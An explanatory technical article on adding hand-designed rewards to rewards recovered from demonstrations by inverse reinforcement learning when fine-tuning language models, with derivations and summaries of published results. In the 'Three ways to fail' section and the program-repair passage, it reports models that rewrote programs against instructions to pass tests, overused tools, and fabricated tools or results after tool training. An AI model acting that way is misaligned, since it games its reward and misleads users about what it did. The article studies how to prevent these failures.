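# Combining a reward recovered from demonstrations with hand-designed rewards when fine-tuning language models

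## What does it mean to add a hand-designed reward to a recovered one?

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Developers often fine-tune a model to add a single capability, such as using a software tool or keeping to a file format, without changing what it already does well. One proposal is to train the model on the sum of two rewards, where a reward is a number that scores a piece of behaviour. A training program infers the first reward from examples of good behaviour, and a person designs the second by hand for the new capability.

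### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, appends it and repeats. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this process in terms from control theory. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. In the paper's example, the state is "The color of the sky", the first action is "is" and the second is "blue". The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so "policy" also refers to the model's distribution over complete responses to a prompt.

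A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that the developer wants the model to treat as good behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), known in robotics as behaviour cloning, trains the model to copy demonstrations by giving their tokens high probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely, so nobody has to supply the ideal answer.

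A model trained on a reward for long enough can drift far from where it began, so developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward to discourage this. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy, and the penalty grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the copy's. It is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and large when the new model often writes things the old one would almost never have written. The penalty applies whether the change is good or bad.

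Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but nobody knows how to write one for much of what people value in an answer. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, called the recovered reward, under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) explains that this gives developers an explicit objective they can inspect, use to pick the best of several candidate answers, or optimize further, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives them only a model that reproduces expert answers. Some methods train a separate scoring model to obtain the recovered reward, while *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) derives it from a model that has already gone through SFT.

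### A chat assistant that needs a calculator

Suppose a company has a chat assistant that learned from many thousands of demonstrations, including patient explanations, letters of condolence, recipes and admissions of ignorance. None of the demonstrations used tools. The company now connects the assistant to a calculator. When the model writes a call containing an arithmetic expression, the software evaluates the expression and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there.

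The company does not want the model to call the calculator every time a number appears. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) gives the example that 347 × 28 warrants a calculator and 2 + 2 does not. Target queries are the prompts on which the developer wants the new capability, and other queries are all the rest. General performance is the quality of the model's behaviour on other queries, compared with the model before the hand-written reward was added. Prompts on the same subject can fall into either group. A question about catering for 140 wedding guests at £37.50 a head is a target query, while "what is 2 + 2?" belongs with the other queries because it doesn't need a calculator call.

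### Why the simpler routes fall short

Teaching calculator use by running SFT again would require demonstrations that contain calculator calls. These may not exist, and people find it laborious to write ideal answers in bulk; as Sun and van der Schaar point out, most people are better at choosing between two answers than at composing one. A program can sometimes produce the demonstrations instead. In *ARCHER*, Dixit, Patel and colleagues (2026) wrote a rule-based compiler that turns worked solutions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, into traces with explicit calculator calls. This works because GSM8K's solutions, unlike ordinary chat data, already mark their arithmetic in a form that software can parse.

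Even after imitating the compiled traces, the model still skipped tool calls, sent the wrong expression, ignored the returned result, or answered before finishing the work. Its tool recall, which measures whether it makes the calls a problem needs, was 0.58 after the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.79.

That second stage used a hand-written reward, part of which would suit the chat assistant. An auxiliary reward is one that a person writes for a single added capability or property. The tool reward in *ARCHER* depends on whether the reference solution uses the calculator. If it does, a response gets 0.2 for making at least one call, up to 0.2 for calls that have a result attached, and up to 0.6 for results that match what the calculator returns. If it doesn't, the response gets 1 for making no calls and 0.8 for making any.

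Every term in that formula concerns the calculator. An assistant that computes 347 × 28 = 9,716 with a proper call gets full marks even if it then insults the user or invents a fact. A letter of condolence scores 1 as long as it contains no call, even if the letter is grotesque. Dixit and colleagues combine the tool reward with a reward for a correct final answer, which has twice the weight, and smaller terms for format and process. None of those terms covers tone or honesty either, which is reasonable for a maths solver but inadequate for a general assistant.

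*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) reports the same gap in program repair. Models trained on a reward for passing unit tests, which are automatic checks of a program's behavior, produced patches that passed, but they tended to rewrite the program from scratch despite instructions not to. SFT on human patches produced the small, tidy edits a programmer would make, but these often failed to fix the bug.

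A KL penalty is a serious alternative to a recovered reward, and the two are closely related mathematically. The penalty keeps the new model close to an earlier one whose behavior was acceptable. Still, Damani and colleagues found it generally less effective than a reward learned from demonstrations at keeping outputs varied and similar in structure to human work.

### The proposal

The proposal is to train the model on both rewards at once:

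total reward = recovered reward + weight × auxiliary reward

The developer chooses the weight. An example with invented scores shows how the sum is supposed to work. A user asks how many pens are in 347 boxes of 28, and the assistant could answer in three ways.

| Response | Recovered reward | Auxiliary reward | Total at weight 0.1 | Total at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous, no call, wrong number | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
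| Curt, calls the calculator, right number | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Courteous, calls the calculator, right number | 1.8 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The curt and courteous answers that make the call earn the same auxiliary reward, but the courteous one earns a higher recovered reward. At a weight of 1, the courteous answer with the call scores highest. At 0.1, guessing still scores highest, because the auxiliary reward for the call is too small to make up for resembling the demonstrations slightly less. Raising the weight above 1 never puts the curt answer ahead of the courteous one, but only because both already earn the maximum auxiliary reward. If a second or third call earned more, a large weight would favour whichever answer made the most calls.

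On other queries, such as a request for a condolence letter, the hope is that general performance survives the added reward. Every letter without a calculator call gets the same auxiliary reward, so the recovered reward alone determines how those letters rank. This hope depends on the recovered reward being sound, including on text with calculator calls, which no demonstration contained. It also depends on the training algorithm getting close to the best behaviour under the summed reward, even though a parameter change made for one kind of prompt can alter the model's answers to another.

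The two rewards can also be multiplied. Damani and colleagues do this with a learned reward and a pass-or-fail check, so a wrong answer gets zero reward no matter how human it looks, and there is no weight to choose.

### Origins in robotics

The idea comes from imitation learning for driving and robot manipulation. A policy that copies human drivers will drive like them, but an engineer may need it to meet a requirement that the recordings don't reflect, such as a safety rule or a preferred lane. Li, Tang and colleagues (2023) named this task policy customization in *Residual Q-Learning*. In one of their simulations, a car drives through traffic on a three-lane highway, and the added reward favours the rightmost lane. The customized car kept to the right where it could and still overtook other vehicles. The test did not involve human drivers, because one of the starting policies was trained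 on a known driving reward and the other was trained to imitate the first.

Their formula puts the weight on the recovered reward instead of the added one. Dividing by that weight gives the version above without changing how behaviours are ranked. Li, Tang and colleagues say that one plausible route is to recover a reward with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and then add the new reward to it. But they argue that practical IRL has to train a reward and a policy together and can do worse than plain imitation, so they chose a method that never computes the recovered reward explicitly. They also acknowledge that earlier work on "reward augmentation" trained on essentially the same sum, but to help a policy while it was still learning to imitate rather than to alter a finished one. *Residual-MPPI* (2024) later customized continuous-control policies without training them further, including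 GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent.

The problem is harder for language models in one respect, because most of the behaviour at risk is unrelated to the new skill. A calculator matters to only a small share of what people ask a chat assistant, whereas a lane preference matters at nearly every moment of a drive.

### Three ways to fail

When the two rewards are combined, the model may fail to learn the skill, give answers to target queries that are worse in some other respect, or behave worse on other queries. Most of the direct evidence so far comes from training on hand-designed rewards alone, so it shows the problems that the recovered reward is meant to prevent.

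Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If an assistant never writes a calculator call, the training algorithm has no calls to reward. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a prompt on which all 16 sampled responses were wrong offered little signal for improvement. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) describes a more complete failure in models learning to query a database of linked facts. When the only reward was for an exactly matching final answer, training collapsed, and none of 3,531 outputs was in a valid format. A model may also have learned a skill only partly. On a set of hard arithmetic word problems in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), GPT-5.5 left out many calculator calls that would have helped.

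Responses to target queries can get worse in other ways even when the new skill looks perfect. The assistant may get the number of pens right but stop explaining how, or ignore a request to answer in one sentence. The wholesale rewrites in program repair are another example. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, cites several studies in which models followed instructions less faithfully after training that emphasized long reasoning or purely checkable results. It recommends adding an explicit instruction or format component to the reward, or at least testing for this decline separately.

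Damage to other queries is the easiest to miss, because nobody is checking them. Its mildest form is a needless tool call. Kumar and colleagues explain that when one reward for a correct final answer covers the whole response, training reinforces every step in it, including a call that contributed nothing. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), Zeng, You and colleagues saw tool calls rise by 65 percent during this kind of training. Such calls can reduce accuracy as well as waste time. On easy GSM8K problems, which the models mostly solved unaided, switching tools on lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points among models with reinforcement training in tool use, and by 14.5 points among general open models. The smaller loss in the first group suggests that the training is not the only cause. A bonus for calling tools seems to increase the harm, at least in some models. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use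 Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), an extra reward of 0.1 for correct answers that used an image-zooming tool increased both the benefit and the harm from calls in a model that had little prior familiarity with the tool.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) report in *The Reasoning Trap* that a 7-billion-parameter model invented tools or results more often after it was trained to use tools, which is more troubling than wasted calls. Its score on a separate tool-calling benchmark rose from 13.6 to 23.5. But when asked questions that required a tool it did not have, such as the current time in a particular village, it invented a tool or a result in 34.8 percent of cases before training and 90.2 percent afterwards. When the only tool on offer was irrelevant, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, the rate rose from 54.7 to 100 percent. Its scores on two standard tests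 of instruction following fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, so a developer who relied on those tests would have seen almost nothing wrong.

It is unclear how much of this the tool reward caused. When Yin and colleagues repeated the training with the same data and reward but no written reasoning before each call, the rate of invention with no tool available rose only to 41.4 percent. They conclude that the reasoning step is the main cause. But the model trained without that step also learned much less of the task, scoring 0.28 on it against 0.45 with reasoning, so part of the difference may reflect how far each model had moved from its starting point.

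## How is a reward recovered from demonstrations of text?

The first term of the combined reward must be computable for any response, including responses unlike any of the demonstrations. A model trained with SFT already provides such a term with almost no extra computation. Under standard IRL assumptions, the log-probability it gives a token is a reward, up to a correction that doesn't change which behaviour is best. Training a separate scoring model takes more computation and can be unstable.

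### Text generation as a decision process

With the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, call the prompt s₁ and the first token a₁. The state s₂ is then the prompt with a₁ on the end, and so on until the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Nothing random happens between one state and the next, so all the uncertainty lies in the model's own choices. (Text that a calculator returns doesn't fit this pattern, because the model didn't choose it. The derivations below leave tools out.)

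A reward r(s, a) scores the choice of token a in state s. The total reward of a response is the sum over its tokens, with no discount for later ones. A policy could maximize this total by always giving the same answer to a prompt. People vary their answers, and two good letters of condolence may have hardly a sentence in common. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, therefore assumes that the demonstrator maximizes total reward plus a bonus for variety. At each step, the bonus is a positive weight α times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible tokens.

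Two quantities then describe the prospects at each point in a response:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

Here s′ is the state after adding token a, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Q(s, a) is the value of choosing a now and behaving optimally afterwards. V(s) is the value of the state itself, meaning the reward and bonus that an optimal policy can expect from there on. A finished response has a value of zero. The optimal policy is

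π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α)

This policy is called soft-optimal because it favours tokens with high Q without ruling any token out. The formula comes from maximizing the average of Q plus the entropy bonus at a single state, with the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each token to zero shows that Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) must be the same number for every token. The constraint fixes that number at V(s).

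Suppose the text so far is "I am sorry for your", and only three continuations matter: "loss" with a Q of 2, "trouble" with 1 and "car" with 0. When α is 1, V is 2.41 and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A smaller α puts more of the probability on the continuation with the highest Q, so when α is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

### Why supervised fine-tuning is a form of IRL

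On the token process, IRL is equivalent to SFT, even though IRL searches over rewards and has to find the best policy for each candidate reward in order to judge it. Li, Vu and colleagues proved this in *Beyond Imitation*, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached the same result at about the same time in *Generalist Reward Models*. Both proofs build on inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), a 2021 method by Garg and colleagues that searches over Q instead of rewards.

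Maximum-entropy IRL looks for the reward under which the demonstrations do as well as possible compared with the best policy for that same reward. The best policy's expected reward and entropy bonus, counted from the prompt onwards, is V(s₁) by definition. For a single demonstration, the quantity to maximize is therefore

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) − V(s₁)

The definition of Q rearranges to r(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁). Substituting this gives

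Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₁)

The subtracted values are now V(s₁), V(s₂) and so on up to the finished response, whose value is zero. That leaves exactly one for each token, so the terms pair up differently:

Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)]

By the policy formula, each bracket equals α log π(aₜ|sₜ), so the whole expression is α times the log-probability of the demonstration, which is the quantity SFT maximizes. The argument requires that each state and action determine the next state, that later rewards are not discounted, and that the IRL objective has no extra penalty on the size of the reward.

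The same substitutions show what a single token's log-probability means:

α log π(aₜ|sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A token can be likely because it earns reward immediately or because it leads to a high-value state. For example, suppose α is 1 and a response has two tokens. The prompt has a value of 3, the state after the first token has a value of 2.5, and the tokens earn rewards of 0.2 and 2.1. Their log-probabilities are 0.2 + 2.5 − 3 = −0.3 and 2.1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.4. These add up to −0.7, which is the total reward of 2.3 minus the prompt's value of 3. The intermediate values always cancel, so total log-probability and total reward rank all responses to one prompt in the same order.

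Adding a difference of state values to a reward is called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it doesn't change which policy is optimal, so a developer can use the log-probability as a reward without estimating the state values. It also means that demonstrations don't determine a single true reward, since any number of shaped versions explain them equally well.

Every policy, even that of a model with random weights, is soft-optimal for some reward, because α log π(a|s) is always such a reward. The equivalence alone therefore doesn't show that the recovered reward is meaningful. It is meaningful only to the extent that SFT has fitted the model's probabilities to good demonstrations, which the theorem doesn't measure.

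Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive SFT from an objective with a KL penalty towards the base model (the model before fine-tuning) instead of an entropy bonus. They argue that an entropy bonus suits language poorly because it favours spreading probability over the whole vocabulary, which could damage what the model learned in pretraining. With the KL penalty, the recovered reward depends on the ratio of a token's probability after fine-tuning to its probability before, so a token scores well if fine-tuning has made it more likely. They also point out that the base model's log-probability is constant during SFT. It therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, so nothing in ordinary SFT keeps the model close to the base model.

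As a remedy, they took smaller steps by cutting the SFT learning rate for Mistral-7B from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, and then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, was 21.5 percent, compared with 15.6 percent at the usual learning rate. This fits their explanation, though a lower learning rate can also help for other reasons.

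### Dense-Path REINFORCE

Li, Vu and colleagues turned the equivalence into a training method. Their reward for a token is

log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

where π_SFT is the fully fine-tuned model and π_half is a copy saved halfway through the same SFT run. A token earns a positive reward if the second half of training made it more likely and a negative one if it made it less likely.

The researchers illustrate the reward with a word problem. Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and she works 45 hours. The correct answer is $460. They edited the solution so that the overtime line multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the scorer, the wrong "2" received a low reward, while most other tokens kept nearly the same reward as before. The resulting wrong total also scored lower than the correct one. This is a single hand-made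 example, but it shows how a dense reward, which scores every token, can help locate an error. *ARCHER*'s tool reward is one number for a whole response.

Training, which they call Dense-Path REINFORCE, goes as follows:

1. Fine-tune a base model on the demonstrations with SFT, saving a copy at the halfway point.
2. Freeze both versions, and start a third model as a copy of the finished one.
3. Have the third model write a response to each of a batch of prompts from the demonstration set.
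4. Score every token in those responses with the formula above.
5. For each token, add up the rewards from that token to the end of the response.
6. Raise or lower the token's log-probability in proportion to that sum, then repeat from step 3 with new prompts.

Step 6 uses the REINFORCE update. Many other reinforcement learning algorithms also train a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. Li, Vu and colleagues avoided using a critic because the leftover V terms make those predictions hard to learn. In REINFORCE, a term that depends only on the state adds nothing to the average gradient.

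They tried the method on four models that had only been pretrained: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Gemma-3-4B. The demonstrations were 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a public collection whose answers come from other language models, and they used the same prompts for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the SFT model on three sets of instructions. A win rate of 50 percent means no difference. For MT-Bench, where conversations are scored from 1 to 10, the table gives the SFT model's score followed by the trained model's.

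| Base model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval with no halfway baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 5.74 → 6.01 | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 6.83 → 7.29 | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 5.23 → 5.65 | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 5.32 → 5.54 | 50.6% |

The trained models beat their SFT versions in every comparison, without new prompts or human preferences. They also had higher win rates than models trained with SPIN and GSIL, two other methods that use only demonstrations. Giving the same reward as a single sum at the end of each response worked nearly as well for three of the base models, usually within three points. For Mistral it did much worse, scoring 46.6 percent on AlpacaEval against 61.0 for token-by-token rewards. So most of the benefit doesn't seem to depend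 on scoring individual tokens, except for Mistral, which had the lowest MT-Bench score after SFT.

The last column shows the results when Li, Vu and colleagues removed the halfway model and used log π_SFT alone. The gains disappeared, and win rates ranged from 40.3 to 50.6 percent across the three instruction sets. They attribute this to length. A probability is never above 1, so its logarithm is never above 0, and every extra token can only lower the total. A hundred-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 scores −22, while an unhelpful five-token reply scores −6 even if its tokens each have a probability of only 0.3. A model that maximizes this total therefore learns to stop early. Subtracting the halfway model's log-probability removes most of the effect, because each extra token lowers both models' log-probabilities and the decreases largely cancel.

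This failure occurred because the experiments left out the entropy bonus. The theory permits log π_SFT as a reward when the bonus is included, because the SFT model is then already the best policy for its own log-probability and training would not shorten its answers. The experiments used only a tiny KL penalty, with a weight of 0.00001, so training pushed the model towards whichever response had the highest total log-probability.

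Subtracting the halfway model's log-probabilities also changes what the reward measures. By the same identity, those log-probabilities encode a recovered reward, so the difference measures what the second half of training added. Anything the model had fully learned by the halfway point receives almost no reward. That could matter for a developer who wants the recovered reward to protect existing behaviour, since courtesy learned early in SFT would barely affect it. The case for this baseline is empirical and doesn't follow from the derivation. When Li, Vu and colleagues varied when they saved the copy, performance was best near the middle. Earlier copies inflated the rewards and made them noisier, and later ones were too similar to the final model to give a useful signal.

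They tested two other parts of the theory. Putting an estimate of the V terms back into the reward lowered win rates by 1.8 to 8.9 points, although in theory the two versions have the same optimum. Giving later tokens less weight also lowered performance, which peaked when every token had full weight, as the derivation assumes.

### Reading the reward from a model's logits

Li, Xu and colleagues use a model's scores even more directly. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. It converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which is the same form as the soft-optimal policy. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore treat the logits as Q and compute what they call the endogenous reward from the definition, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′). This takes no further training.

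The reward of an individual token isn't unique under this scheme, because adding the same number to every logit in a state changes Q and V but not the probabilities. The total reward for a response is α times its log-probability plus V(s₁). Since V(s₁) is the same for every response to a given prompt, these shifts don't change the difference in total reward between two responses to that prompt.

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that values computed from logits are meaningful. They fine-tuned four copies of Llama-3 on separate quarters of a chat dataset, then used each copy to rate the intermediate steps of solutions to maths problems. The four copies ranked the steps almost identically. Models with different training data or a different base model still agreed to some extent. This is evidence that the values are consistent, though models can agree on a wrong ranking.

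Li, Xu and colleagues tested accuracy more directly with RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scoring responses by their endogenous reward, picked the better one 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the best of four purpose-built reward models. When prompted to judge the responses in words, the same Qwen model reached at most 64.6 percent. The endogenous reward's accuracy ranged from 91.2 percent on safety and 84.7 percent on chat to 53.2 percent on code. On the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard, its accuracy was 49.4 percent, no better than chance, though three of the four purpose-built models did worse. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has already been trained as an assistant, so its endogenous reward may reflect more than imitation.

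The endogenous reward also responds to instructions. Li, Xu and colleagues put a different system prompt in front of the text to be scored for each of four domains. The reward agreed with 76.9 percent of the preferences in academic data when given the academic prompt, and with 30.4 percent when given the entertainment prompt. A developer could therefore use a prompt to specify which standards the reward should apply, but a careless prompt could also change the reward considerably.

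When Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward, with a KL weight of 0.01, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, to 10.7 on Minerva. In the sample they print, the original model drifts into nonsense and then into Python code, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution. Some of the improvement may come from suppressing unlikely, rambling continuations, as one would expect from training on log-probability without the entropy bonus. The researchers also prove that a second round of this training would bring no further improvement, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward and extracting a reward from it would return the same one.

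### A critic trained against the model

The methods above get their reward from a model already trained to imitate the demonstrations. Adversarial IRL instead trains a scoring model, the critic, to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs. Training alternates between updating the policy to score higher and updating the critic on the policy's new outputs.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this to written reasoning and named their version R-AIRL. A critic that merely separates the expert's text from the model's can succeed by relying on style, so they sorted examples by answer. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any model solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions that the researchers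 corrupted, for instance by flipping a plus sign. If the critic gives a token the probability D of belonging to the positive group, the token's reward is log D − log(1 − D).

They trained the critic for 250 steps first, then updated it three times for every policy update. They also compared supervision at the last token only, at every fifteenth token, and at every token. The table compares the last-token version, which was usually the best, with SFT on the same demonstrations and with reinforcement learning that uses a program to check the final answer. The figures are the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions from many fields) and MedReason (clinical questions).

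| Test | Model | SFT | R-AIRL, last token | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
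| MedReason | Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine cases, by about 14 to 16 points on GSM8K and by less than two points elsewhere. The answer checker beat both in all nine cases, so a recovered reward can't replace a reliable check where one exists, although it comes close on grade-school arithmetic.

R-AIRL uses a kind of check, since it compares the model's final answer with the expert's. When Fanconi and colleagues removed that comparison for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56 percent to 31 percent. So the method relies heavily on tasks in which two solutions can share an answer. Most of the chat assistant's demonstrations, such as letters of condolence, have no final answer to compare, and a critic for such text would need another way to avoid judging by style.

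With a reward on every token, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4 percent on GSM8K, far below SFT. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the policy's rewards noisy. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not. In Dense-Path REINFORCE, by contrast, token-level rewards did better than a single summed reward. One difference is that Dense-Path REINFORCE keeps its two scoring models frozen, whereas R-AIRL's critic changes throughout training.

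The critic remained useful after training. Fanconi and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised accuracy in 26 of 27 combinations of model, test and supervision scheme. The failed Qwen2.5-7B run gained the most, 17.4 points, but still scored below the SFT model. They also inserted one error into each of a set of correct solutions and located the sharpest drop in reward. When the critic scored every token, this drop fell within one token of the error in 48 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12 percent by chance.

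### Two methods from 2024

In one direct forerunner of these methods, *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), Li, Zeng and colleagues proposed learning a reward and a policy together from demonstrations alone. They choose the reward so that its best policy, subject to a KL penalty, gives the demonstrations the highest probability. They showed that this amounts to raising the reward of each demonstration while lowering the reward of the model's own response to the same prompt. Preference training makes the same kind of comparison, but with a response people rejected in place of the model's own.

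Their small example shows how the result differs from SFT. A model starts with equal probabilities for three responses, and the only demonstration is the third. SFT pushes the probability of that response to 1. If the reward can't exceed a limit R and the KL penalty has weight β, the IRL solution gives it a probability of exp(R/β)/(2 + exp(R/β)). When R is twice β, the demonstrated response ends up at 0.79 and the other two share the remaining 0.21. Together, the cap on the reward and the KL penalty let the model keep some of what it could do before, which makes IRL attractive for preserving general performance.

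One version of their method trains a separate reward model, and the other expresses the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. They tested the second version on a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had already been through SFT. Its average over six standard tests rose from 59.48 to 61.03 percent. SPIN, which they showed to be a special case of their method, reached 61.02 percent, so the more general form barely improved the average.

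Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach at Google DeepMind and rewrote IQ-Learn as SFT with one extra term. Leaving out a discount for later tokens, the loss for each token in a demonstration is

−log π(a|s) + λ [V(s) + log π(a|s) − V(s′)]²

The first part is the ordinary SFT loss. The bracket is the earlier identity rearranged, so it contains the recovered reward in units of α. The extra term discourages large recovered rewards, and setting λ to zero gives SFT again. Because the loss needs only the demonstrations, training takes little more time than SFT. For the smallest model timed, an update took 196 milliseconds instead of 189. Accuracy improved slightly across summarization, translation and grade-school maths, and outputs became more varied. On small datasets, the extra term also prevented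 the overfitting that occurred with plain SFT.

Their analysis of the rewards is less encouraging for methods that read a reward directly from an SFT model. They had models respond to every prompt in a validation set and checked whether the total recovered reward correlated with standard measures of quality. For plain SFT, the rank correlation was close to zero on every task, between −0.05 and 0.04. With the extra term, and with a tenth of the training data coming from the model's own outputs, it was 0.64 for one measure of summary quality, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for grade-school maths.

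The gap between these near-zero correlations and the endogenous reward's 70.2 percent on RM-Bench may arise because the two tests make different comparisons. RM-Bench compares two responses to the same prompt, whereas Wulfmeier and colleagues pooled responses to different prompts. Their totals therefore include V(s₁), which varies from prompt to prompt and, in a plain SFT model, contains the arbitrary constant in the logits. Their extra term restricts that constant by linking the values of neighbouring states, which may account for part of the improvement. If so, the correlations understate how useful an SFT model's reward would be in training, because a constant that depends only on the prompt does not affect which response reinforcement learning favours.

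## How far can a recovered reward be trusted on behaviour the demonstrations never show?

A recovered reward scores any response, including one that calls a calculator when no demonstration did. There is some reason to trust the score for text that resembles the demonstrations, but very little for calculator calls, which the auxiliary reward encourages.

### What demonstrations leave open

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, a problem known as non-identifiability. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how far those rewards can differ, assuming unlimited data from a soft-optimal demonstrator and a known α, the weight on the entropy bonus. For ordinary text, where each token leads to only one next state, the rewards can differ only by potential-based shaping. *Fast Rates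 for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous settings. It proves that a change to the reward preserves soft-optimal behaviour if and only if the change gives no action an advantage under the optimal policy, ignoring events of zero probability.

Shaping does not disturb a sum with another reward. Suppose it adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each token's reward, where Φ is any function of the text so far that equals zero for a finished response. Like the state values earlier, these terms cancel over a whole response, leaving only the prompt's term:

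Σ shaped reward + w × auxiliary reward = Σ r + w × auxiliary reward − Φ(s₁)

Here w is the auxiliary weight. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which response scores highest. In the earlier two-token example, a response with a total reward of 2.3 had a log-probability of −0.7. Another response with a total reward of 1.9 would have a log-probability of −1.1. If the second response also gets an auxiliary reward of 1 for a calculator call, it scores 0.6 higher than the first, whether the auxiliary reward is added to the total reward or to the log-probability.

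The V terms cancel only if rewards are undiscounted and the model writes the whole response. A calculator breaks the second condition because the software inserts a result partway through, so the model resumes in a different state from the one where it stopped. If the developer scores only the model's own tokens, the total still contains V(before the result) − V(after the result), which varies between responses. Scoring the inserted digits too would remove that term, but it would penalize the response for digits the model couldn't predict. Four digits with a probability of 0.1 each would lower the total by 9.2.

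Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a more general result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When a reward may depend on an action's outcome, a reward learned under one set of rules for what follows an action is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under a different set, however similar the two sets are.

### The missing scale

Demonstrations don't determine the scale of the rewards. If every reward and α become ten times larger, Q and V do too, and dividing by α in the policy formula cancels the factor, so the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't change. Treating log-probability as the reward sets α to 1 by convention.

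This is harmless while the recovered reward is used alone. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a close relative of the soft-optimal demonstrator, a wrong guess about the temperature (the counterpart of α) still gives a reward that ranks all policies correctly. It becomes a problem when a developer adds a second reward that doesn't change scale with the first. The table repeats the pens example with an auxiliary weight of 1.

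| Response | Recovered reward | Total | Recovered reward × 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous, no call, wrong number | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20 | 20 |
| Curt, calls the calculator, right number | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Courteous, calls the calculator, right number | 1.8 | 2.8 | 18 | 19 |

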